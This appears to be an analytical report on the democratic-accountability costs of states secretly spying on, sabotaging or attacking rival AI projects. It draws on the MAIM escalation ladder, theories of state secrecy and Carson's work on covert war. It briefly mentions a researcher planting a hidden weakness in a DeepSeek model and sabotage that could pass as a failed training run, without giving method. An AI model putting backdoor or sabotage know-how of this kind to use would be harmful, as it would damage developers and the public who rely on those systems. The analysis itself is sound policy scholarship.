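# The costs to democratic accountability of a secret conflict between states over AI

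## What a secret conflict over AI would be

In a secret conflict over artificial intelligence (AI), states spy on, hack, sabotage or otherwise attack one another's AI projects and conceal some or all of what they do. Discussion centres on the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI systems. States have used the same methods in parts of earlier rivalries, particularly over nuclear programmes. They hide such acts partly to protect the people and methods involved, and partly because an open attack might provoke the other side to retaliate.

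Concealment of this kind is hard to reconcile with democratic accountability, in which citizens and their elected representatives find out what a government does, judge it, and restrain or replace the people responsible. An attack on a foreign AI project could bring retaliation on the attacker's own population. If the government has told nobody about the attack, voters cannot weigh that risk and legislators cannot refuse to fund the operation. Secrecy might still be justified if it prevents a war.

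### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The main motive for a secret conflict over AI is fear of being overtaken. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments can form very different estimates of who is ahead. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could cancel an opponent's nuclear deterrent by locating its missile submarines or producing a missile defence without gaps. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unjustified fear of losing the deterrent could make states quick to act in a crisis.

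In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this precedent to AI and argues that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace between AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025.

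Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that races to build it will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control, which leaves its rivals at its mercy. Rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases. They also have the means, because large data centres are difficult to protect. By the paper's estimate, burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. A government that understands this will expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and so will not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM),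 after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without inviting its own ruin.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage against any state that seeks AI dominance, as both a policy and a description of the present. On this view, the superpowers are already in this position and need only recognise it. This is a strong claim, and it rests on reasoning about the technology and a comparison with nuclear deterrence, since nobody has seen a state try to stop a rival's AI project this way.

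The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues arranges the possible attacks as a ladder of escalation, in which each step increases the intensity or scope of the conflict, up to open or nuclear war. The first two columns below follow the paper, and the third is this report's assessment of how far an attacker could conceal each step.

| Rung | What it involves | Can the attacker hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' communications, devices and buildings | Yes, possibly for years |
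| Covert sabotage | Hidden interference that slows or spoils the making of a model; theft of a finished model also sits at this level | Yes; the victim may take the damage for an ordinary fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Visible disruption of a data centre or its power supply | The damage, no; the attacker's identity, sometimes |
| Physical attack on data centres | Strikes on the buildings or on the power plants that feed them | The damage, no; the attacker's identity, rarely |
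| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, or threats to targets unrelated to AI | No |

A government can therefore fully conceal an action only on the lower two rungs. On the higher rungs, it can usually only decline to say that it was responsible.

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a limited attack as the opening of a war. But they also recommend cyberattacks over missiles, partly because some of them leave few signs and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". A state could follow both pieces of advice by announcing that it is ready to attack and hiding each attack. This matters for accountability because its citizens might approve of deterrence in general and never learn when, how often or with what result their government had acted. It is also unclear how much such attacks would deter, because a rival that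 blames a failed project on its own engineers would not take the failure as a warning.

### Kinds of secrecy

Governments conceal operations in several ways that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech. A covert action is an operation meant to influence conditions abroad without the sponsor's role being apparent or acknowledged. American law defines it in nearly the same words and imposes reporting duties. The standard example in this field is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists and analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally accepted responsibility.

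In a clandestine operation, the government hides the operation while it is under way, for tactical reasons, and may acknowledge it afterwards. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft flew undetected to Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor and bombed it. The Israeli government announced the raid the next day, when it no longer needed surprise, so Israeli voters and foreign governments could argue about the decision knowing who had made it.

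An open secret is a widely known act that the responsible government refuses to acknowledge. American drone strikes in Pakistan were an open secret for years. Newspapers counted the strikes and the dead, but officials in Washington declined to confirm that the campaign existed until President Obama spoke of it publicly in 2012. A covert action can become an open secret when outsiders expose it, as happened with Stuxnet.

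Spying aims to learn something, and lawyers generally treat it separately from operations that aim to change something, so it doesn't fit neatly under any of these terms. The distinction will matter when a break-in, such as one at an AI company, could serve either purpose.

### Four audiences

An operation can be secret from some groups and known to others. A government that attacks a rival's AI project may hide the attack from the rival government, the rival's public, its own legislature, its own public, or any combination of these, and its reasons for doing so differ for each group.

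Hiding an attack from the rival government protects the operation, since engineers who know of a sabotage attempt will look for it and repair the damage. Hiding it from the rival's public makes it easier for leaders who know of the attack to let it pass, as they may prefer to do, because their citizens are not demanding revenge. Keeping the public unaware can suit both governments, so the victim sometimes helps to keep the attack secret.

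Accountability depends on informing the attacker's own legislature and public. A government can tell legislators about an operation in a closed session, and the rival learns nothing if they keep it secret. But a government cannot tell its own citizens without also telling the rival government and, unless censorship prevents it, the rival's citizens. An official who wants to avoid provoking the rival's public therefore has a reason to leave voters at home uninformed, but a much weaker reason to leave the whole legislature uninformed.

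The four secrets can also end at different times. While Stuxnet went unnoticed, Iranian engineers could not tell why their centrifuges were failing. After 2010 Iran knew it had been attacked, so silence no longer protected the operation from its target, but American and Israeli citizens still received no official account. Once the rival government knows, any case for continued silence at home needs another reason, such as avoiding embarrassment or avoiding putting public pressure on the rival to respond.

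### Hostile acts already on the public record

Most publicly known hostile acts around AI, as of December 2026, are attempts to copy or steal it. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory on what the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, which saves much of the time and money needed to build a new one. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and said they had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Washington Times (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as groundless.

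Being aware of the distillation is a lesser charge than directing it, and the technique has lawful uses. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies routinely distil their own models and that academics often distil other people's for research. The American complaint is about disguised access that breaks the companies' terms of use. Distillation also leaves the original model working, so it doesn't stop the project it copies from. And the American government has complained publicly. The White House made a similar accusation in April, a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

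Other cases involve theft from inside companies and attempts to break in. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from an advocacy group that wants Washington to "go on offense", describes how a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. It also cites OpenAI's report that a Chinese group had tried since at least 2024 to get into OpenAI's systems by sending staff deceptive messages. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that the security company CrowdStrike had linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology firms, though CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. Smugglers have also moved advanced chips past American export controls, and in 2025 the US Justice Department brought several prosecutions over shipments to China.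 Smuggling breaks trade law and helps a rival catch up, but it doesn't damage anyone's AI project.

China has made accusations too. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time, Fortune (2025) reported. The ministry said it had evidence but published none. The centre had no particular connection with AI.

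States have also struck data centres openly, in wartime. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. It suggests that Iran wanted to impose economic costs, to affect or probe services that might support American and Israeli forces, and to disrupt daily life. It does not propose slowing AI development as a motive.

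A second wartime strike came closer to an AI target. On 6 April an American-Israeli attack damaged a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which supports Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel had said that it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside academic institutions. A Sharif professor told the Associated Press, in Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), that the university was "a purely academic institution". The president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) wrote that the strike had destroyed servers and research data gathered over decades. The strike was an open act of war, and the stated reason for it was military use, whatever damage it did to Iranian AI work.

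As of December 2026, there appears to be no credible public report that any state has secretly sabotaged a rival's AI development. Mahmood's title refers to sabotage, but Mahmood writes only that China "may soon" attempt it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge such attacks unlikely at current levels of capability, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI and because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. They expect state sabotage if those conditions change. They also describe a lone security researcher who planted a hidden weakness in a DeepSeek model in 2025, which suggests that the technical barrier may be low.

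This silence is weak evidence either way. The outcome of training a large AI model is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, so successful sabotage might be mistaken for bad luck. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they notice; Mahmood cites security staff who say their employers discouraged them from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that neither company can reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Undetected sabotage is therefore possible, though none of this is evidence that it has happened. People who work on AI security take the prospect seriously. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders from industry, government and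 civil society to rank what the field should do, a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI ranked first in importance.

### What secrecy could cost and what it could prevent

If governments hide a conflict over AI, legislators cannot question, limit or defund operations they do not know about. Citizens cannot consent to the risks their government takes on their behalf, including the risk of retaliation. Governments also lose honest evaluation of their strategy, because the officials who run a hidden programme may be almost the only people able to say whether it works. Later agreements on AI may lose legitimacy if the legislatures and publics asked to support them discover that the signatories had been attacking one another.

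The opposing argument, about escalation, is that an attack nobody admits to leaves both governments freer to keep a conflict small. But Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its forces, and so fight a war it would otherwise have avoided.

No secret AI conflict is available for study, so evidence on both sides has to come largely by analogy from past covert operations, the rules for reporting them to legislators, later assessments of their results, experiments with citizens and officials, and the history of arms control. These analogies are imperfect. Iran's centrifuges stood in a state facility under military guard, whereas the leading American AI projects belong to private companies. Those companies' employees may discover an attack before their government does, and their data centres also serve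 banks, hospitals and millions of ordinary customers. An attack on such a project would be harder to confine to its target, and more people would be able to reveal it.

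## Political theory: whether citizens can consent to risks they are not told about

Democratic governments claim the right to impose risks on their citizens because they have, in some sense, agreed. Few citizens approve a particular risk themselves. They elect representatives, who vote for a defence budget or a treaty, and they can remove those representatives if they dislike the result. Secrecy interferes with both steps. Mokrosinska (2022) argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that people who do not know what the state is doing can neither consent to it nor dissent from it.

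Political theorists have mostly studied this problem in relation to spies, police and wars. Their arguments apply fairly directly to AI because they concern what officials hide and from whom, whatever a secret operation targets.

### Kant, Sidgwick and Bentham

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for public policy in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong, he wrote, if its maxim, the general principle on which someone acts, "is incompatible with publicity". If a ruler has to hide a principle because everyone would oppose it if they knew, Kant reasoned, their opposition is a sign that the principle wrongs them.

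This test allows some secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the raid, but that does not make the raid unjust. The police can publish their principle of searching suspects' premises without warning and still keep the date secret. Kant called the test purely negative, so a principle that passes it may still be unjust for some other reason.

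Kant argued that a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour cannot announce its principle, because the small states would unite against it. But a state strong enough to ignore such an alliance could announce the principle safely, and so would pass Kant's publicity test. Elsewhere Kant seems to have in mind an ideal, rational public, whose objections would not depend on who has more power. Only this reading of the test would count against a superpower that openly threatened to wreck its rivals' AI projects.

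Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by their effect on total happiness, took nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought some acts could be right if done in comparative secrecy but wrong if done openly. For example, a few well-chosen lies may do good, but if society openly accepted them, people would become less reluctant to lie. A government could reason the same way about sabotage, judging one dangerous project worth disrupting without wanting every state to treat sabotage as normal. Sidgwick added that people who hold this doctrine should keep it fairly secret too. That is very hard to reconcile with democracy, because citizens cannot object to a rule of government they have never heard of.

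Jeremy Bentham was also a utilitarian but put much more trust in publicity. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), quotes his argument that disclosing any secret eventually does no further harm, while public scrutiny of officials is always useful. Officials may therefore delay disclosure but not withhold it forever. Bentham made exceptions for defence and foreign relations, where secrecy might be needed indefinitely. A covert attack on a foreign AI project would fall under both.

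### Deciding in public what to keep secret

Modern discussion starts from a dilemma that the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1999. Citizens can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials do, but some policies that citizens want "could not be carried out as effectively or at all" in public (Thompson, quoted in Mokrosinska). A government cannot solve this by asking citizens to approve each operation, because the request would reveal the operation.

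Thompson's answer was that citizens and legislators should openly debate the rules on which kinds of activity officials may hide, and officials should then hide particular activities under those rules. Thompson and Amy Gutmann had set out conditions for this in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Officials may hide the details of a policy, but they must disclose the policy and the fact that they are withholding details. Citizens must be able to judge the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards. Unmarked police cars meet these conditions. The public knows that the police use them and can debate whether they should, without knowing where the cars will be on a given night.

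The legal scholar David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) builds on a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that helps explain these conditions. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are withholding something, and deep if outsiders do not know there is anything to ask about. For example, people can demand to see an agency's photographs of prisoner abuse only if they have heard that the photographs exist.

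Few state secrets are wholly deep or wholly shallow. Pozen judges depth by how many and what sorts of people know of a secret, how much they know and when they learn it. In his running example, the CIA plots to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The secret is very deep if only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know. It becomes shallower when Justice Department lawyers learn of the plot, because they have a different job and may object that assassination is illegal. It becomes shallower still if the president announces that the prime minister must go "by any means necessary", since the public can then guess roughly what might follow.

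Pozen also warns that almost any secret looks shallow if described generally enough. Everyone knows that the United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI, so an official could argue that a covert attack on a Chinese data centre should surprise nobody. But voters who know the aim may not know the means or the danger. Sabotage would become a shallow secret only if the government had at least mentioned it.

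Thompson conceded that some policies "require obscurity", meaning that even a general announcement would defeat them. Pozen thinks the assassination plot may be one, because any hint would prompt people to look for it. The concession creates a problem for Thompson's solution, because officials who want to avoid scrutiny have an incentive to claim that their own policy requires obscurity.

### Whether the public can judge a secret

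Sagar accepts that a democracy may choose to let its government keep secrets, but doubts that citizens can tell a justified secret from an abusive one. They would need the information itself to weigh the harm of disclosing it. The task therefore falls to the executive, whose conduct is in question. Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence".

Sagar thinks Gutmann and Thompson's conditions do not remove the problem, because explaining why a secret is necessary can also reveal sensitive information, and officials decide how much they can safely explain. Sagar's example is the American intelligence budget. For decades officials refused to release even general information about it, saying this would expose intelligence sources and methods. Legislators can sometimes overrule such claims, as Congress did in 2007 when it required the government to start publishing the total.

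Officials can also defend a policy by pointing to successes they cannot describe. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance had been "extremely helpful in protecting America", but that the examples were classified. A minister who said the same about sabotaging AI projects would be at least as hard to contradict, because even a well-informed outsider might be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary failed training run.

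Legislators and judges with security clearances can examine secrets on the public's behalf, but Sagar argues that citizens then have to trust these overseers without seeing what they saw. Bentham favoured disclosing secrets years later, but this depends on officials who may want to protect themselves or their party. Sagar concludes that democracies rely in practice on leaks, and he is uneasy about this because accountability then depends on the character of whoever happens to know the secret.

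This is a good reason to distrust what officials say about particular operations, but a weaker reason to treat deep and shallow secrets alike. A voter who knows that the government has a sabotage policy can still vote for a party that promises to end it, even if the voter cannot judge how well the government uses the policy.

### The case for leaving secrets to elected leaders

The best defence of secrecy starts from the fact that voters in a representative government normally choose leaders to protect them and do not approve each decision. Philosophers call political authority content-independent, meaning that a law binds people because of who made it and how, whether or not they would have voted for it. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* applies this idea to secret uses of power. If authority works this way, citizens can authorise a government to act without knowing exactly what it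 will do.

William Colby, who ran the CIA in the mid-1970s, argued in *Public Policy Secret Action* (1989) that secret operations are compatible with democracy and that a democratic society "must have and respect some secrets" even in peacetime. Pozen, who is much more critical of secrecy, gives a fuller version of the argument. If the public votes for rules that let officials keep certain secrets, officials who follow those rules in good faith and face review afterwards are doing what the public asked. They should not have to pass up an operation that voters would very probably have supported. There is some basis for guessing what voters would support, since Myrick found in *Why So Secretive?* (2020) that Americans prefer openness only weakly and care much more about whether an operation succeeds.

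Suppose a rival state is months away from an AI system that would let it dominate everyone else. Secret sabotage might stop the project, whereas an open attack might force the rival's leaders to retaliate. If asked in advance, many of the attacker's citizens might prefer secret sabotage to either war or defeat. But disclosing the operation to get their consent could start the war they wanted to avoid. If their government did nothing, they would live with the risk of a hostile power's dominance, which they would not have consented to either.

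Mokrosinska treats arguments of this kind as appeals to necessity, some based on the survival of the state and others on the government's ability to act effectively. Mokrosinska accepts that necessity may vindicate officials who act in secret, but denies that it gives them democratic authority. On this view, leaders who sabotage a rival's project to avert a catastrophe may have done the right thing, but cannot claim that voters authorised it.

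Necessity is also often disputed. Mokrosinska's example is the National Security Agency surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Reasonable people disagreed about how serious the threat was and how much privacy to give up for protection, but secrecy had kept them from debating these questions. The danger from a rival's AI project is at least as open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a bid for superintelligence would endanger every other state, while James Fearon doubts that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent. If officials act secretly on one of these views, they decide the question for everyone without public debate.

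Delegation also requires some way for voters to take the power back. Pozen describes a sequence in which citizens choose the rules for secrecy, officials then act in secret under those rules, and citizens later learn enough to judge them. Voters who never learn how officials used the power cannot reward or punish that use in an election, and it is hard to say that voters granted a power they never knew existed. Pozen doubts that anyone can rationally consent to future acts they will not understand at all, and compares a vote to permit deep secrets to a vote to give up voting. An official's guess about what the public would accept is also less reliable when the secret is deep, because testing the guess would mean telling more people.

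Pozen allows that a deep secret could be the lesser evil in an emergency, but regards such a case as a departure from democratic principle, which is close to Mokrosinska's position. The delegation argument therefore works well for secret operations under a public policy but badly for a secret policy. To justify a secret policy, its defenders must appeal to necessity, and officials are the only judges of what is necessary.

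*Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem* (Beitz, 1989) adds objections that would remain even if voters had agreed to everything. Beitz wrote after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels, although Congress had barred the funding. Beitz observes that covert operations are "often manipulative and sometimes anonymous", and cites Robert Goodin's definition of manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the presumed will of the people it affects. A fault that a foreign agency has planted in an AI model fits this definition well, since the engineers may spend months blaming themselves for damage the agency is doing. Anonymity is a further wrong because the victims do not know whom to hold responsible.

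Beitz thinks the crucial question is whether any form of accountability could keep the executive from exceeding its authority. Colby had proposed self-defence and proportionality as limits on covert action, but Beitz replies that Colby's idea of self-defence is "extremely elastic". An AI race would broaden it further, because a government could describe almost any advance by its rival as a future threat.

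### Who would bear the risk

Retaliation for an attack on an AI project would put some people at more risk than others. If the rival retaliated in kind, its likely targets would include data centres and the power plants that supply them, so people who live or work nearby would face more risk than the average voter. The rival might also target company staff directly. Gekker and colleagues include coercion of AI personnel among the hostile acts that the United States should prepare to respond to. Allied countries that host American data centres would also be at risk.

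None of these groups has clearly agreed to the risk. People who live near an American data centre can vote, but they are a small minority, and voters elsewhere might accept the danger on their behalf. Engineers who join an AI company may expect foreign spies to take an interest in their work, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to become targets in a conflict that their own government started in secret. Residents of allied countries have no vote in the matter. People near the Gulf data centres that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026 faced the danger without any say in American policy.

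Theorists differ over what a government owes to such outsiders. Pozen holds that a government has less duty to inform foreigners than its own citizens, even when its actions affect the foreigners more directly. Kant's test concerns the rights of other human beings in general, which would cover people in allied countries and civilians in the rival state whose hospitals or banks depend on the data centre under attack. An allied government could consent for its own population, but only if the attacker told it about the policy.

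People also cannot prepare for a risk they do not know about. Pozen imagines public health officials who say nothing about a new virus for fear of causing panic. Their silence may keep people calm, but it stops them from taking precautions, and knowledge of viruses does not qualify anyone to decide whether calm or precaution matters more. Intelligence officials would face a similar choice after a secret attack on an AI project. A hospital that knew its data centre might become a target could arrange a backup elsewhere, and a company could move staff or guard them better.

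### A declared policy and an undeclared one

Two imaginary policies can be put through the same tests. Under the declared policy, a legislature passes a law that lets intelligence agencies disrupt a foreign AI project once it passes a stated capability threshold. The agencies keep their targets, timing and methods secret, but must publish an account after a fixed number of years. Under the undeclared policy, the agencies carry out the same operations, but only a few officials know the policy exists.

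In *Imposing a Standard*, the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton (1989) complements the philosophical tests with a more practical one, which asks whether an operation could withstand exposure while still under way. He says presidents should also ask whether the operation contradicts their openly stated policy and what they will do if the first attempt fails.

| Test | Declared policy, secret operations | Undeclared policy |
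|---|---|---|
| Kant: could the government publish its principle? | Yes, though a rational public might still reject it | Depends on whether the principle includes hiding the policy |
| Gutmann and Thompson: can citizens judge the policy first and review the details later? | Yes, if the promised account appears | No |
| Pozen: how deep is the secret? | Shallow | Deep |
| Sagar: can citizens tell whether officials are abusing the secrecy? | Not while the operations stay secret | No, and they do not know to ask |
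| Beitz: is the operation manipulative or anonymous? | Partly; the rival has had a general warning | Yes |
| Treverton: could it stand exposure in midstream? | Probably | Probably not |

Kant's test does not cleanly separate the declared policy from the undeclared one, because it requires only that the government could publish its principle, whether or not it does. Officials running the undeclared policy could say that their principle is to disrupt dangerous projects, which is also the principle of the declared policy. They fail the test only if their principle includes hiding the policy from people who might object, since they could not announce that without defeating it. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that in practice officials are more likely to make policies that could withstand publicity if they expect those policies to become public.

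The declared and undeclared policies differ more sharply under Treverton's test. If journalists exposed an operation under the declared policy, citizens would learn of one instance of something they had already debated. Under the undeclared policy, they would learn of the policy and the operation on the same day, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Pozen expects revelations of that kind to cause more anger, because people feel duped when they have had no warning.

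If a state declared the policy, engineers on any project near the threshold would look harder for tampering, and rival governments might publish similar policies, making sabotage more ordinary, as Sidgwick's reasoning would predict. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the state's aim. A state that wants to deter its rivals has to announce its threat anyway, so its officials cannot easily claim Thompson's exception for policies that need obscurity. A state that only wants to slow a rival down, and hopes the rival will blame its own engineers, can claim the exception more plausibly, but it has less basis for saying that its citizens consented.

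Sagar's doubt still applies after the declaration, because the agencies would use classified evidence to decide whether a foreign project had passed the threshold. Until they published their account, the public might not be able to tell a cautious estimate from a reckless one.

In 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed that the United States adopt an AI deterrence strategy with the same structure as the declared policy. A detailed, largely classified framework would guide government agencies, and a short, deliberately less specific public declaration would influence adversaries. The strategy's purpose, to deter theft, sabotage and coercion aimed at American AI, is narrower than that of the imaginary policy. Gekker and colleagues name economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences as responses, and do not propose disrupting other countries' projects.

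American voters could read such a declaration and would know that a classified counterpart existed, so the secret would be shallow. But the declaration is meant for foreign governments, and Gekker and colleagues want to keep some ambiguity about the exact response so that officials keep their freedom of action. That ambiguity would also leave voters unsure what they were approving. If the declaration promised only grave consequences, officials could later decide that these included sabotage, and citizens would know little more about that risk than under an undeclared policy. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the declaration to name every kind of response the classified framework permits, including any attack on a foreign AI project.

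## Strategic theory: why hiding an attack might prevent a wider war

Officials who hide an attack from their own citizens can say that disclosing it would have started a war. The political scientist Austin Carson developed this argument most thoroughly in *Secret Wars* (2018), a study of governments that intervened secretly in foreign conflicts. Three other political scientists reviewed the book in H-Diplo/ISSF's online *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), which includes Carson's reply. Carson writes mainly about soldiers, pilots and weapons and says little about hacking, so his theory needs some adjustment to apply to covert sabotage of AI projects.

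### How hiding an act could limit a conflict

Carson begins with major powers that back opposite sides in a local war. Each wants its side to do well, but none wants large-scale escalation, meaning a war that spreads across a region or brings the major powers into open combat with one another. It could still happen for two reasons. Hawks may push their leaders to retaliate for every provocation. Each government may also mistake the other's limited step for the start of something larger.

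Secrecy reduces pressure from hawks by hiding the provocation from them. If a government secretly sends pilots to a war, the rival's newspapers do not report it and the rival's leaders can choose not to respond. The intervening government has also made no public commitment that its own hawks could hold it to.

Secrecy can also reduce misreading, though less obviously. Carson argues that major powers almost always detect a rival's covert intervention. As Winter-Levy (2019) explains in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of Carson's book, the leaders who detect it learn that the intervener cares enough about the war to take part but is restrained enough to avoid an open provocation.

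Those leaders must decide whether to expose what they have found. Carson calls their silence collusion, although the cooperation is mostly tacit. American officials colluded in this sense when they kept quiet about the Soviet pilots they had discovered fighting in the Korean War. Carson argues that governments may also refuse to acknowledge open secrets, such as operations the press has exposed, because by refusing they still signal to the rival that they want to keep the war small.

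Carson's theory correctly explains both what governments did and why in 12 of the book's 16 interventions, according to John Schuessler's review in the H-Diplo/ISSF exchange. That is a good record for a theory of this kind. Dan Reiter, another reviewer, warns that governments often conceal or destroy the evidence of secret operations. He adds that the surviving record may be thinnest for operations that are recent, small or run by authoritarian states, and a Chinese operation against an American AI company could fit all three descriptions.

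The two parts of the theory need different amounts of secrecy. Hawks stay quiet if nobody finds out about an attack, but the rival's leaders can see restraint in it only if they know that it happened and roughly who was behind it. If engineers never discover that someone tampered with their model, their government learns nothing from the tampering. If they discover it a year later, their government may wonder how many other failures were attacks, and may not be reassured by the attacker's discretion.

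The governments in Carson's cases also shared some conventions. When a state called its soldiers "volunteers", others understood that it wanted to limit its involvement. Reiter observes that Carson's book does not explain where such conventions come from. Governments have no comparable experience with AI sabotage, so an attacker cannot be sure that its rival will read a hidden attack as limited.

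### Hiding from hawks or hiding from doves

Before Carson, many scholars explained secrecy in the opposite way. They argued that leaders are often more willing to use force than their citizens are, and hide operations to avoid objections from doves. Carson does not deny that this happens, but argues that it cannot explain why rival governments keep each other's secrets.

The two explanations have opposite implications for accountability. If leaders are hiding an attack from doves, they are evading the check that elections and legislatures are supposed to provide, because the public would have refused to allow it. Disclosure would then reduce the fighting. If leaders are hiding the attack from hawks, secrecy may have spared the public a war, because people might have demanded more force than was wise had they known. In that case, disclosure could increase the fighting.

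Whether a government informs its legislature about a hidden attack gives some evidence of its motive for hiding it. Leaders who fear hawks have little reason to keep the attack from a discreet legislative committee. According to Carson, a closed briefing on a covert cyber operation can even help them by showing hawkish legislators that the president is doing more than it appears. Leaders who fear doves have a strong reason not to tell the committee, since its members may try to stop the operation. This evidence is not conclusive, because a government might also stay silent for fear of leaks.

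Schuessler asks what democracy looks like if both explanations are true. He suggests that the diplomat George Kennan and the political theorist Hans Morgenthau may have been right to think the public too dovish in peacetime and too hawkish in wartime. Carson likes the idea that timing matters and replies that secrecy can serve many political purposes. *Secret Wars* covers only what happens once a crisis or war has begun.

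That restriction weakens the theory's support for a secret attack on an AI project in peacetime. Nobody would yet be calling for revenge, and voters might reasonably ask why their government was risking a war over another country's computers. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the debate over AI sabotage in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney suggests that the American public does not make AI dominance a priority but would badly want to avoid a nuclear war, and therefore lists democratic accountability among the reasons the United States might negotiate instead of escalating.

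If Delaney is right, well-informed voters would help contain a conflict over AI, and a government that kept them uninformed would remove a source of restraint. Delaney also describes the opposite possibility, in which hawks portray any settlement as submission and prevail. Public opinion could harden quickly once people learned that a foreign state had wrecked a project at home. Carson's argument is therefore more persuasive for attacks during an existing confrontation than for the attack that begins one.

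### What the reviewers dispute

Jessica Weeks, a reviewer in the H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, doubts that secrecy is as attractive to democratic leaders as Carson supposes. In Carson's theory, leaders care mainly about the national interest, whereas much political science assumes they care most about staying in power. A leader who fights secretly appears to be doing nothing. The public tends to want firmness in the conflicts Carson studies, so political opponents would call that leader weak.

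If the operation leaks, Weeks argues, voters may feel that the government subverted checks and balances, even if they would have supported the operation itself. Weeks thinks these dangers may explain why the book contains so few covert interventions by democracies. The only significant one without an open counterpart was the American intervention in Afghanistan from 1980, when a war-weary public was unlikely to press for more fighting anyway.

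Carson accepts that secrecy can look like inaction. One solution is to combine a moderate public response with a riskier hidden one, as President Lyndon Johnson did by fighting openly in Vietnam and covertly in Laos. Press coverage of an unacknowledged operation can also reassure hawks, though it makes escalation somewhat harder to control. Carson guesses that leaders who take their country into a major war will usually struggle to stay in office, so even selfish leaders often have reason to show restraint. Carson does not directly answer the point about checks and balances.

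Combining open and hidden measures can also mislead voters. A government might publicly restrict chip exports to a rival while secretly sabotaging its data centres. Voters would then judge the government by the export controls, which are less dangerous, and might think they understood its whole policy.

Weeks also questions where the risk of escalation comes from. Carson treats it as a condition that leads leaders to choose secrecy, but leaders partly create it by choosing dangerous operations. A government that sabotages a rival's AI project and then conceals the sabotage to prevent a war is managing a danger it created. It may even have chosen sabotage because it expected to keep it secret. In that case secrecy made the attack possible, and limiting escalation afterwards does little to justify that secrecy.

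Carson replies that no leader controls escalation alone, because the opponent and outside powers also make choices. Carson also rejects Weeks's suggestion that the type of government might explain both the risk-taking and the secrecy, since Adolf Hitler, Leonid Brezhnev and Harry Truman all used covert intervention. These are fair answers to anyone who blames the intervener for all of the danger, but the intervener is still partly responsible.

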